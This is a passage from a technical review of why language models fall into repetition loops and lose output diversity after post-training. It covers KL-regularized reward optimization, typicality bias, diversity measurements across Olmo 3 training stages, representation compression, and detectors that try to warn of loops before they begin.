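A value near 1 means the component changes slowly. When λ exceeds 0.8, the method shrinks that component until λ is slightly below the threshold. The correction is strongest for recent tokens, and its strength halves about every 140 tokens into the past. The method leaves the keys unchanged because altering them would change which tokens the model attends to.

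In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base read the first 1,000 tokens of an encyclopedia article on Heidegger and generated another 1,000. At a temperature of 0.7, damping the persistent directions raised the share of outputs that avoided collapse from 8% to 56%. With next-token entropy fixed at 1.0, equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, the share rose from 5% to 33%. Damping random directions by the same amount helped less, which suggests that the persistent directions matter.

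However, Du and Tanaka-Ishii counted an output as avoiding collapse if its correlation dimension stayed above 8, so the circularity affects the outcome too. The damping acts on values that feed into the next-token predictions, so it could raise the dimension of those predictions without increasing the variety of the text as much. Du and Tanaka-Ishii also counted exact loops for ordinary decoding, but the main comparison of the two methods relies on dimension.

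Two language models rated outputs that had avoided collapse, as a check on whether damping lowered the quality of the text. Their ratings showed no significant difference between the methods in coherence, style or new information. One of the judges, GPT-5-mini, gave both methods only 2 to 3 points out of 10 for new information, so a high dimension doesn't guarantee that a text adds much new information.

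The sampling settings may have made ordinary decoding look worse. All the experiments used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which can leave a loop's next token as the only candidate. Chen and Wang calculate that if the program applies the temperature before the threshold, as one common library does, this happens at T = 0.7 once the token's probability before temperature scaling reaches 0.823. Part of the collapse at low temperatures may therefore come from the threshold removing all other tokens.

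The intervention also doesn't distinguish confinement from learned copying. Induction heads use the stored values to copy earlier tokens, so damping those values may weaken the copying. The comparison with random directions shows that not every disturbance works equally well, but copying could rely on the persistent directions.

Values of λ near 1 are also not specific to collapse, since the largest λ was already close to 1 in most layers during a normal run. Around the start of a collapse, the second largest λ fell towards zero in some layers, leaving a single persistent direction. In a loop that alternates between two tokens, the component that separates them changes sign at every step, so it has λ = −1 and the method would not alter it.

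Tests on 60 other encyclopedia articles and two instruction-tuned models gave similar results, again measured by dimension, though the instruction-tuned models resisted collapse slightly better than the base model. The experiments are good evidence that the stored values help sustain this kind of collapse, but they don't show that confinement starts it.

### A census of fixed points

Nicolás Vera Zúñiga's *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* studies text generation without randomness, using only the last two tokens as context. Starting from a random pair, the model adds its most likely next token, drops the oldest, and repeats. Some starts end at a fixed point, a token that the model then writes forever. Vera Zúñiga ran 96 starts in each of 17 models.

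The clearest comparison is between Pythia and GPT-Neo, two transformer families trained on the same large collection of English text, the Pile.

| Model | Starts ending at a fixed point | Starts ending at the most common final token |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 80% | 79% |
| Pythia, 160 million | 43% | 43% |
| Pythia, 410 million | 46% | 45% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 37% | 41% |
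| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 0% | 54% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 4% | 59% |

In every model except the smallest GPT-Neo, the most common final token was a line break. Pythia tends to follow a line break with another one, while GPT-Neo reaches line breaks just as readily but then generates a different token. This difference holds at every size tested, so neither the training text nor the number of parameters fully determines whether a model has such fixed points. Removing near-duplicates from the Pile made little difference, with 43% of starts reaching a fixed point in the 410-million-parameter Pythia.

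The two families differ in their tokenizers and training procedures as well as their architectures, and any of these could have caused the difference. Finding the cause would require changing one factor at a time. Signal-propagation theory hasn't predicted the difference.

The link to repetition loops in ordinary text is also untested. In *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026), widening the window from two tokens to 16 eliminated the fixed points in four of six models. Placing the same nine-token passage before the two tokens raised the share from 21% to 98% in one Falcon3 model but lowered it from 43% to 2% in a Pythia model. The census therefore describes how models continue tiny fragments without a prompt, and its results may not apply to normal use.

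The state can also be a whole text. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), models repeatedly paraphrased their own previous answer. Under greedy decoding, most soon settled on one sentence or cycled through a few. Random sampling delayed this. As in the census, the endpoints differed between models.

### Phase transitions with temperature

A phase transition is a sharp change in a system's overall behaviour as a quantity such as temperature varies. Strictly, it is defined only for infinitely large systems. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima, 2024) reports one at a sampling temperature of about 1. Generated text becomes repetitive below that temperature and incomprehensible above it.

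Their main experiments used Pythia-160M. For each temperature and text length, they generated 10,000 texts without a prompt or removing unlikely tokens. They then replaced each word with its part of speech and measured whether a proper noun at one position made another at a later position more likely. A loop that contains a name creates this correlation over any distance.

At T = 0.4, the correlation levelled off above zero. At T = 1 it fell slowly, in proportion to distance to the power −0.2, and at T = 1.6 it fell faster. The sum of the correlations over the whole text kept growing with text length below T = 1 but levelled off above it. Larger Pythia models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and small GPT-2-type models in five other languages behaved similarly.

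These results establish a marked change in the measured texts, but it is harder to prove that order would last in infinitely long texts. Farid's measurements suggest that the score gap in a loop stops growing. If so, the model eventually leaves every loop at any temperature above zero. With Δ = 5 and T = 0.4, it writes about 270,000 copies on average before leaving. The correlation curves come from sequences of 1,024 words and punctuation marks, which are far too short to show whether the correlation would eventually fade.

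A sharp transition can also come from the way an experiment feeds a model its own output. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026), the model repeatedly replaces each token in a ring based on its neighbours. Pythia-410M showed a sharp transition near T = 0.44, below which line breaks took over the ring. Models trained to fill gaps in text showed no such transition. In Pythia, adding one start-of-text token cut the share of line breaks at very low temperature from 74% to 24%. Nakaishi and colleagues generated text normally, so this particular problem doesn't apply to their result.

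They also argue that natural language lies at a critical point, partly because its correlations also follow a power law. Kühn and Rosenow (2026) provide a counterexample in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*. They built an artificial language in which sentences grow from a branching tree, and calculated the exact next-token probabilities. Correlations weaken with every branch that separates two tokens, but doubling the distance between the tokens adds only about two branches, so the correlations follow a power law. This held at every temperature they tested, with no sign of a transition.

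A power law alone is therefore poor evidence for a critical point. The artificial language also showed no lasting correlation at low temperatures, so lowering the temperature doesn't produce one in every language. But the artificial language has 16 symbols and a fixed tree, so it may be too simple to represent a real model.

Nakaishi and colleagues also note that the model predicts real text best at T = 1, close to the transition. This only weakly supports their argument, because training minimises prediction error at that temperature.

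Their most relevant result for signal-propagation theory concerns models early in training. At initialisation, Pythia-160M showed neither a phase transition nor repetition, even at T = 0.6. Around step 32, its low-temperature texts consisted mostly of line breaks or "the the the". The long-range correlations appeared around step 128, and a wide variety of repeated phrases only around step 1,000. A model that has learned little beyond which tokens are common would be expected to produce the early output whether or not its internal vectors have collapsed. The phrase loops appear only after the model has learned much more about language.

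## Mode collapse after alignment training

Base models already fall into repetition loops, but mode collapse appears mainly after post-training. The main mathematical explanation for mode collapse starts from the objective that post-training optimises. It applies to any network flexible enough to reach the optimum, and it does not involve layers, attention or initial weights.

The problem extends well beyond metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues' dataset for *Artificial Hivemind* contains 26,000 open-ended requests of the kind people make in practice, with more than 31,000 human preference ratings, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026). In an example from the blog post *The Hivemind of Language Models*, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini all recommend *Moon* as an underrated science fiction film. Random initial weights don't favour any film, so the shared preference must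 come from training, whether from overlapping pretraining text or similar post-training.

### What the objective rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with pairs of answers that people have compared. A reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. On its own, this goal can lead to text that exploits flaws in the reward model, so the usual objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

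average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y) is the current model's probability for a complete answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model, a copy saved before this stage. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers drawn from the current model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. The number β sets the weight of the penalty and is unrelated to the β that measured the sharpness of attention.

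To find the optimum, imagine moving a little probability from answer b to answer a. The average reward changes in proportion to r(a) − r(b), where r is the reward. The penalty changes in proportion to β times the difference between ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) and ln(π(b)/π_ref(b)). At the optimum no such move can help, so r(y) − β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must have the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives

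π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The best possible model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward.

The rewards come from raters' comparisons. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, if a share p of raters prefers answer a to answer b, the reward gap is ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely and 60% of raters prefer the first. The gap is then ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1, so the model would give the first answer about 98% of the time. With β = 1, it would match the raters' 60–40 split, and with β = 0.01, it would give the second answer about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts.

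In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proved this result for both RLHF and DPO, which has the same optimum but doesn't use a separate reward model. They report that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, an 80% majority becomes 99.9999%.

Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty, which both keeps answers plausible under the reference model and keeps the current model's own probabilities spread out. They give the second effect its own weight, α. In the 60–40 example, raising α to 0.2 while β stays at 0.1 changes the odds to 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1, so the second answer's probability is 12% instead of 2%.

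In a test of the method, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor. After ordinary DPO, the model kept using the same name for the doctor. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 produced more names but also strings of nonsense, because temperature flattens the probability distribution at every token and one bad token can ruin the text that follows. Doubling α relative to β flattens the distribution over whole answers, and it increased variety with much less damage to the text.

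Amplifying the majority preference is sometimes right. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement is probably error. If a 60–40 split arises because some raters misread the answers, a model that nearly always gives the majority's choice is better than one that copies the split. But if the split reflects taste, the same training removes a legitimate alternative. The objective can't separate the two cases because the reward gap is 0.41 in both.

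*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but reaches the opposite conclusion, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer with a nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability. That is true, but the probability can be so small, for example one in 400 quadrillion, that the answer almost never appears in practice.

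### When several answers are equally good

When a program checks the answers, all correct ones get the same reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, showed what the optimum does in this case by comparing two answers:

ln(π(a)/π(b)) = ln(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β

If the rewards differ by 0.1 and β is 0.001, a common setting, the probability of the better answer relative to the other increases by a factor of about 10⁴³. If the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and this ratio stays the same for any β.

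Suppose a reference model solves a problem by a common method 30% of the time, by a rare method 2% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. After ideal training with a small β, the common method has 94% of the probability and the rare one 6%. The answers are much less varied overall because the errors are gone, but the ratio between the two correct methods is still 15 to 1. In this case, reinforcement learning preserves an imbalance from the reference model, and weakening the penalty can't correct it.

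GX-Chen and colleagues correct mode collapse by changing the reward. Each good answer y gets the reward of z plus β · ln(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)), where z is the most likely good answer under the reference model. Substituting this reward into the optimal policy cancels π_ref(y), so all good answers become equally likely. The change increased variety without lowering quality in language models and in models that generate molecules. Because the architecture and starting weights stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the reward itself narrows the outputs.

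*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* makes a stronger claim about equally good answers. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path that training takes when it only maximises reward. The logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes then changes at the rate

p_a · A_a − p_b · A_b

where p is an outcome's current probability and A, its advantage, is its reward minus the current average reward. Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the more common one has a larger p and so gets the bigger boost.

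The effect can be large. If two correct answers start with probabilities of 12% and 8%, and wrong answers have the remaining 80%, then under the equation the first answer's share of the total probability of correct answers rises from 60% to 89% by the time the wrong answers fall to 1%.

With a KL penalty and equal rewards, training that runs long enough to reach the optimum restores the original 60–40 ratio. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that collapse is inevitable and that the penalty merely opposes it. The equation also gives every outcome its own adjustable score, whereas in a language model, an update that favours one answer changes the probabilities of many others. In a small grid world with four equally good regions, ordinary training did concentrate on one. Dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurred led the model to cover all four.

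### A preference for familiar text

Raters may also create reward gaps between answers of equal quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar and predictable text, which they call typicality bias. They model the reward as an answer's true usefulness plus α · ln π_ref(y), where α now measures the strength of this bias. Putting that reward into the optimum gives

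π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among equally useful answers, only the first factor determines relative probability. Its exponent is above one whenever α is positive, so training sharpens the reference model's distribution over these answers, much as lowering the sampling temperature would. This happens even if the reward model and the training are perfect.

To test for the bias, they took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. Raters found the more typical answer more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using the base version of Llama 3.1 405B to measure typicality, and at 0.65 using another base model.

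The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, which would turn odds of 2 to 1 into about 100 to 1. But Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is 100 times larger for an answer of 100 tokens. Dividing α by 100 to correct for this lowers the exponent to 1.06 and the resulting odds to 2.1 to 1. If one answer is more typical by 0.5 in log-probability per token, its odds would still grow by a factor of about 17. Some of the preference for typical answers may also be reasonable, since familiar wording can make an equally correct answer easier to follow.

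Changing the prompt recovers much of the lost variety. When asked to name a US state, models kept giving the same few, such as California and Texas. Zhang and colleagues instead asked for several answers with a probability for each, and Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities came close to how often each state appears in a large pretraining corpus. On creative writing, this kind of prompt increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Post-training therefore leaves much of the knowledge of alternatives in the weights but makes the model unlikely to use it when asked for a single answer.

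### Three training routes from one base model

The formula for the optimum covers only some stages of post-training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss at each stage in 13 seven-billion-parameter checkpoints from the Olmo 3 family. All descend from the same base model, by three routes:

- Three Think checkpoints, one after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked solutions from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
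- Three Instruct checkpoints, after the same three kinds of training, but on shorter answers from a wider range of sources.
- Six RL-Zero checkpoints, for which reinforcement learning started directly from the base model.

The thirteenth model is the base model. Each model gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, covering summaries, code, mathematics, stories, instructions and contested questions about values. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning and measured diversity as the mean semantic distance between the final answers. The table shows changes in diversity as percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

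| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

On the Think route, nearly all the loss of variety came from supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate examples. Reward maximisation and typicality bias can't have acted directly at that stage, although they may have shaped the teachers. The most likely reason for the loss is that two related teachers give similar answers. DPO removed much more variety on the Instruct route than on the Think route, probably because there was more left to remove.

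On story prompts, the final Think model's stories were more varied in wording than the base model's but more similar in meaning. A measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the semantic distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Measuring word variety alone would therefore have missed the collapse. A language model acting as judge preferred the Think model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

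Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning narrowed the answers. They made the Think models skip it by inserting an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points on the tasks with checkable answers, but diversity hardly changed, except for a small rise on stories and formatting instructions. They conclude that the collapse lies in the weights and that changes at inference time alone can't address it. Their test supports the first conclusion, but the second is too broad, given how much variety Zhang and colleagues recovered by changing the prompt.

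### Fewer errors or fewer ideas

Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. If a base model gives eight different wrong answers to a sum and a trained model gives none, diversity has fallen but no useful variety has been lost. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only, on the six tasks where a program can check them. For example, if diversity falls by 0.10 overall and by 0.06 among correct answers, 60% of the loss is real narrowing.

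| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following formatting instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three benchmarks) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

These shares are approximate. Measuring diversity among correct answers requires at least two of them, so the measurement probably excludes the base model's answers to the hardest problems, where they might have varied most. The result for programs also depends on the measure, because a sentence-embedding model can give similar embeddings to programs with different structures. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs, the Think models' solutions looked more uniform than the HumanEval figure suggests.

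Real narrowing reduces the benefit of sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On school mathematics problems, this voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4, but the Think model already solved 93% of them and had little room to improve. An algebra benchmark gives a fairer comparison, because an RL-Zero model and a Think model without written reasoning both solved about 49% of its problems. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

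No such check is possible for stories or contested questions, where the Think models lost some of the most variety. On a set of questions about values, the diversity of their answers fell by 78%. We can't tell from semantic distance which views disappeared, or whether the remaining answers still disagree in substance.

### Fine-tuning towards less variety, or more

If supervised fine-tuning passes on the diversity of its examples, models that fit the examples more closely should lose more variety. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found this pattern. The better a model predicted new answers from its fine-tuning distribution, the less its stories varied, and training on more examples reduced variety further.

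They also compared base models with their official instruction-tuned versions, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family and from 1 to 70 billion in Llama 3. The stories opened with "Once upon a time", and a language model labelled features such as the setting, genre and main character's name. Larger base models told more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models told less varied ones, probably because they fit the narrow examples more closely. Asking the instruction-tuned models for several different stories in one prompt increased variety, but not to the level of the base models.

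One proposed remedy separates what to write about from how to write it. During pretraining, each document comes with labels for its topic and other features, and the model learns to produce the labels first. Fine-tuning then updates the model only on the answer, so the model keeps producing a wide range of labels. A 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way recovered about 85% of the lost variety in stories.

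Fine-tuning can also make a model too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures diversity by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. Dividing the model's chance by the human one gives a ratio that is above one when the model's answers vary too little and below one when they vary too much. If people split 60–40 between two answers, their chance of a match is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A model that splits 98–2 has a chance of 0.96 and a ratio of 1.85, while one that splits evenly has a chance of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.96.

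On questions from three large social surveys, three of four small instruction-tuned models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on enough human answers, all four had ratios close to one. On programming problems, the same models started with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards one from both above and below. In small transformers trained on artificial languages, where the correct probabilities are known exactly, training on limited data produced too much variety in some cases and too little in others.

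Skobelev and colleagues prove that the chance of two sampled answers coinciding differs between the model and the target by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. This bound is useful for a survey question with a few options but usually uninformative for long answers. Two probabilities can never differ by more than one, and the divergence for a 200-token answer reaches one if the model's average excess error is 0.005 per token.

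These results are compatible with the heavy losses of diversity in Olmo 3. In both cases the model imitates the answers it was trained on, and answers from two teachers vary less than answers from thousands of survey respondents.

### What a shared architecture rules out

The Olmo 3 checkpoints have the same architecture and depth and started from the same pretrained weights, yet their final diversity ranges from 34% to 93% of the base model's. As with repetition loops, a theory of architecture and initial weights can't explain the difference.

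The comparison with RL-Zero is weaker than it appears. The RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model, so reinforcement learning had not changed them very much. They may have kept some of their variety for that reason.

The first stage of the Instruct route is better evidence. It began from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, and fine-tuning on broader data typically recovered 40% of that loss. The similar final levels of the two full routes don't show that architecture sets a floor, because the base and RL-Zero models have the same architecture and are well above that level. The survey experiments also show that fine-tuned models can match human variety.

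Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, varied the training signal directly. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two answers that expressed opposite sides of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. Although the copies started out identical, each came to favour the side it was trained on, even when the original model leaned the other way, and the preference carried over to topics absent from training. Longer training strengthened the preference, and so did a weaker KL penalty, as the formula for the optimum predicts.

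Signal-propagation theory also has difficulty explaining Springer and colleagues' size comparison. Variety changes with size in opposite directions in base and instruction-tuned models, but any effect of depth or width that is fixed at initialisation would be the same in a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Architecture could still influence how quickly a model fits narrow examples. Testing that would require giving the same post-training to models with different depths or initial weights, which none of these experiments did.

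### Compressed representations after reinforcement learning

The better case for geometry concerns trained vectors. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference in 2025, followed the last-layer vectors of several open models through training. They took the final token's vector for each of 15,000 web texts and calculated how many directions the vectors effectively use:

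RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the total variance along the i-th main direction. If four directions have equal shares, RankMe is 4. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, it is about 2.6.

In Tülu 3.1, an assistant built on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, RankMe rose during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then fell steadily during reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. As RankMe fell, the model produced fewer alternative solutions. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, it solved more competition mathematics problems than its predecessor when both had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when both had 256.

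Sampling a model many times can reveal solutions it rarely finds. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds. If training lowers the rate to 0.1%, that chance drops to 23%. The decline at 256 attempts therefore suggests that reinforcement learning made some rare solutions rarer, while making common ones more reliable.

Compression could in principle cause such a loss. If two prompts call for different methods but their final vectors become nearly identical, the output weights can't easily produce different predictions for them. This compression resembles representational collapse more than rank collapse, because RankMe compares vectors from different texts.

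The effects of individual training stages are evidence against compression as a general cause of mode collapse. Supervised fine-tuning expanded the representations in Tülu, but it caused nearly all the loss of variety on the Think route of Olmo 3. DPO also expanded Tülu's representations, and it reduced variety on Olmo 3's Instruct route by 23 points. If compression caused the loss of variety, these stages should have compressed the representations instead. However, the comparison is between different model families, and nobody has reported both measurements for the same checkpoints.

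Pretraining shows a similar mismatch. In the OLMo and Pythia models, RankMe fell during the first steps, then rose, and later fell again. During the second fall, the models became much better at answering factual questions. Base models still give more varied answers than their post-trained versions despite this compression, which suggests that compression alone does not destroy variety.

RankMe also doesn't detect one simple way that training can reduce variety. Suppose training doubles the length of every final vector and leaves the output weights unchanged. All score differences double, which has the same effect on sampling as halving the temperature. But each direction keeps its share of the variance, so RankMe stays the same. RankMe can also fall without the answers narrowing, if training compresses the vectors along directions that hardly affect the output scores.

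The compression may instead be a result of training on the reward. A model that learns to answer many mathematics problems with the same few methods will make similar predictions in many places, and similar predictions tend to go with similar final vectors. Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational". They did intervene on the vectors in one test. When they kept only the ten strongest directions in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, its accuracy on science questions fell from 84% to 23%. This shows that the weaker directions carry information the model needs, but the test did not measure how varied the model's answers were.

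The modified rewards of GX-Chen and colleagues could help test whether compressed representations cause the loss of variety or only accompany it. These rewards increase variety without acting on the representations directly, so measuring RankMe during training would show whether the representations expand as well. If variety returned while RankMe stayed low, compression could not have caused the loss. If both rose, a further experiment would still be needed to expand the representations without changing the reward and see whether the answers became more varied.

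## What the theory can and cannot predict about safety

Safety researchers mostly want to know how a trained model will behave, such as whether it will stop writing, follow its instructions, refuse a dangerous request or deceive its user. Signal-propagation theory describes the network before training. Its inputs are the architecture, the number and width of the layers, the number of attention heads, the size of the random weights and the strength of the skip connections. Some calculations also use the length of the text and how similar its tokens are at the start. From these, the theory predicts how similar the token vectors are at each layer and how large the gradients are. These results indicate whether the network can begin to learn, as in Giorlandino and Goldt's map of trainable networks. To predict behaviour, a theory also has to describe how training changes the weights.

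### Training that leaves the features unchanged

The simplest theory of training relies on an odd property of very wide networks, which is that each weight hardly has to move. In a layer with 10,000 units, changing each output weight by about 1% of its typical size can change the network's output substantially, because training pushes all the small changes in the same direction. With a million units, 0.1% is enough. For such small changes, the output f for an input x is almost a linear function of the weights θ:

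f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ stands for the initial weights, and the gradient ∇f lists how strongly each weight affects the output. The neural tangent kernel compares these lists for two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

If the same weights affect both outputs, K is large, and training on x′ also changes the output for x. Suppose both outputs start at 0, K(x′, x′) is 1 and K(x, x′) is 0.5. Training the network to output 1 for x′ then raises its output for x to 0.5, while training it to output −1 for x′ lowers its output for x to −0.5.

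The kernel depends only on the architecture and the random initial weights, so methods like those of signal-propagation theory can calculate it. But networks with the same kernel learn opposite behaviour from opposite training targets, so even this simplest theory needs the training data to predict behaviour.

This limit also leaves out much of what language models learn. The Kempner Institute's *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* explains that the hidden representations don't change during training, so the network learns no features (internal representations suited to its data). It couldn't form an induction head, for example, because training has to match that head's queries to the right keys.

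### Limits in which features change

Greg Yang's *Tensor Programs* papers showed that infinitely wide networks can learn features if the initial weights and learning rates scale correctly with width. This recipe is called μP. It also changes how a transformer computes attention scores from the dot product of a query and a key, each with N coordinates. For random vectors, the dot product grows like √N, so the standard design divides it by √N. Training aligns queries with keys, which can make the dot product grow like N, so μP divides by N.

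Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, analyzed how transformers train in several infinite-size limits. If the size of each head, N, grows while the number of heads stays fixed, all the heads in a layer end up doing the same thing. If the number of heads grows instead, they can remain different. As the theory predicted, enlarging each head in language models trained on web text lowered the loss much more with the standard division of attention scores by √N, which keeps the heads different.

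Results for very deep networks show that similarity at initialisation can reveal little about learning. The calculation by Noci and colleagues implies that rank collapse can be remedied by multiplying each layer's contribution by 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. But in the infinite-depth limit, this scaling effectively freezes the weights inside the attention and MLP layers. If N also goes to infinity, every token attends evenly to all the others throughout training. With a factor of 1/L, the layers learn, but the random contributions that shape the initial vectors disappear.

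Predicting a particular model's behaviour with these equations requires the exact batch of training examples at every step. For Olmo 3, that would mean trillions of tokens of pretraining text in training order, followed by all of its post-training data. The exact theory covers plain gradient descent, but most transformers are trained with Adam. Solving the equations for realistic models also takes so much computation that Bordelon and colleagues trained wide networks and measured those instead. Anyone with all the necessary inputs could likewise train the model and test it directly.

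Other theorists study single components. For example, *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) develops a Bayesian theory of how attention heads learn to copy earlier tokens. Copying is worth learning only if the training text repeats itself, so a theory of this kind would also need to describe the data.

### Outputs that never end

Even a harmless loop wastes computation. *Nougat* (Blecher, Cucurull and colleagues, 2023) presented a Meta model that turns images of scientific pages into text. The model fell into loops on 1.5% of test pages. An average page took about 1,400 tokens, but a looping page could run to the limit of 4,096. The model processed six pages at a time, so if each batch finishes only when its longest page does, loops would delay about 9% of batches. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly about deliberate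 attacks, describes how such waste affects large services. Providers can serve fewer requests, and users wait longer and pay more.

A repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, can ruin the text. In Farid's experiments, it removed the loops but made 73% of the outputs incoherent. Training the model to continue after a mistake works better. Blecher and colleagues did this by randomly replacing some tokens in the training text, and failed conversions of unfamiliar documents fell by 32%.

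The remaining option is to detect loops and stop them. Nougat's detector takes the highest token score at each step and calculates the variance of these scores over a window of 15 tokens. This variance keeps changing in ordinary text but becomes nearly constant in a loop, so the detector measures how much it varies over the last 200 tokens and reports a loop when the result falls below a threshold. This method can catch loops in which a few words change with each repetition, but only after the loop has formed.

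Text-based detectors have the same limitation. Lazaridis and colleagues check whether the output ends with the same sequence of 5 to 40 tokens three times in a row. Xu and colleagues check whether fewer than 20% of the generated tokens are distinct and measure how much the text can be compressed.

Signal-propagation theory calculates the average similarity between tokens, which would be a poor detector of phrase loops because the positions within a loop stay distinct. When Farid followed GPT-2 through the ten-token loop "He was a man of great wealth and power.", each position in the loop approached its own fixed vector. A detector could instead compare each vector with the one ten tokens earlier.

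An early warning would be more useful, because it would leave time to stop or restart the answer before the loop begins. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, tested whether detectors could provide one for Apertus, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained linear probes, which calculate a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer's vector, to respond from 256 tokens before a loop. They set each detector's threshold so that about 5% of normal responses would trigger a false alarm. The table shows the share of each detector's flagged loops in which the first alarm came before the loop began.

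| Detector | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on internal vectors | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Best rule based on repeated text | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Rules based on the model's confidence | 11–13% | 10–12% | 5–8% |
| Random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |

Rules based on confidence did worse than random alarms because confidence rises only after the text has begun to repeat. The probes' median first alarm came 172 tokens before the loop in Apertus and 137 before it in Llama, but 108 tokens after it began in Mistral. All three models have 32 layers, so depth doesn't explain why Mistral's loops are harder to predict.

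The usual way of scoring such detectors hides these differences. A rule that only checks whether a response has reached the maximum length separates loops from normal responses almost perfectly, but it can never warn of a loop in advance. The probes may also rely partly on length, because most loops in Apertus and Llama start after a normal response would have ended. On types of task the probes were not trained on, the share of early alarms fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

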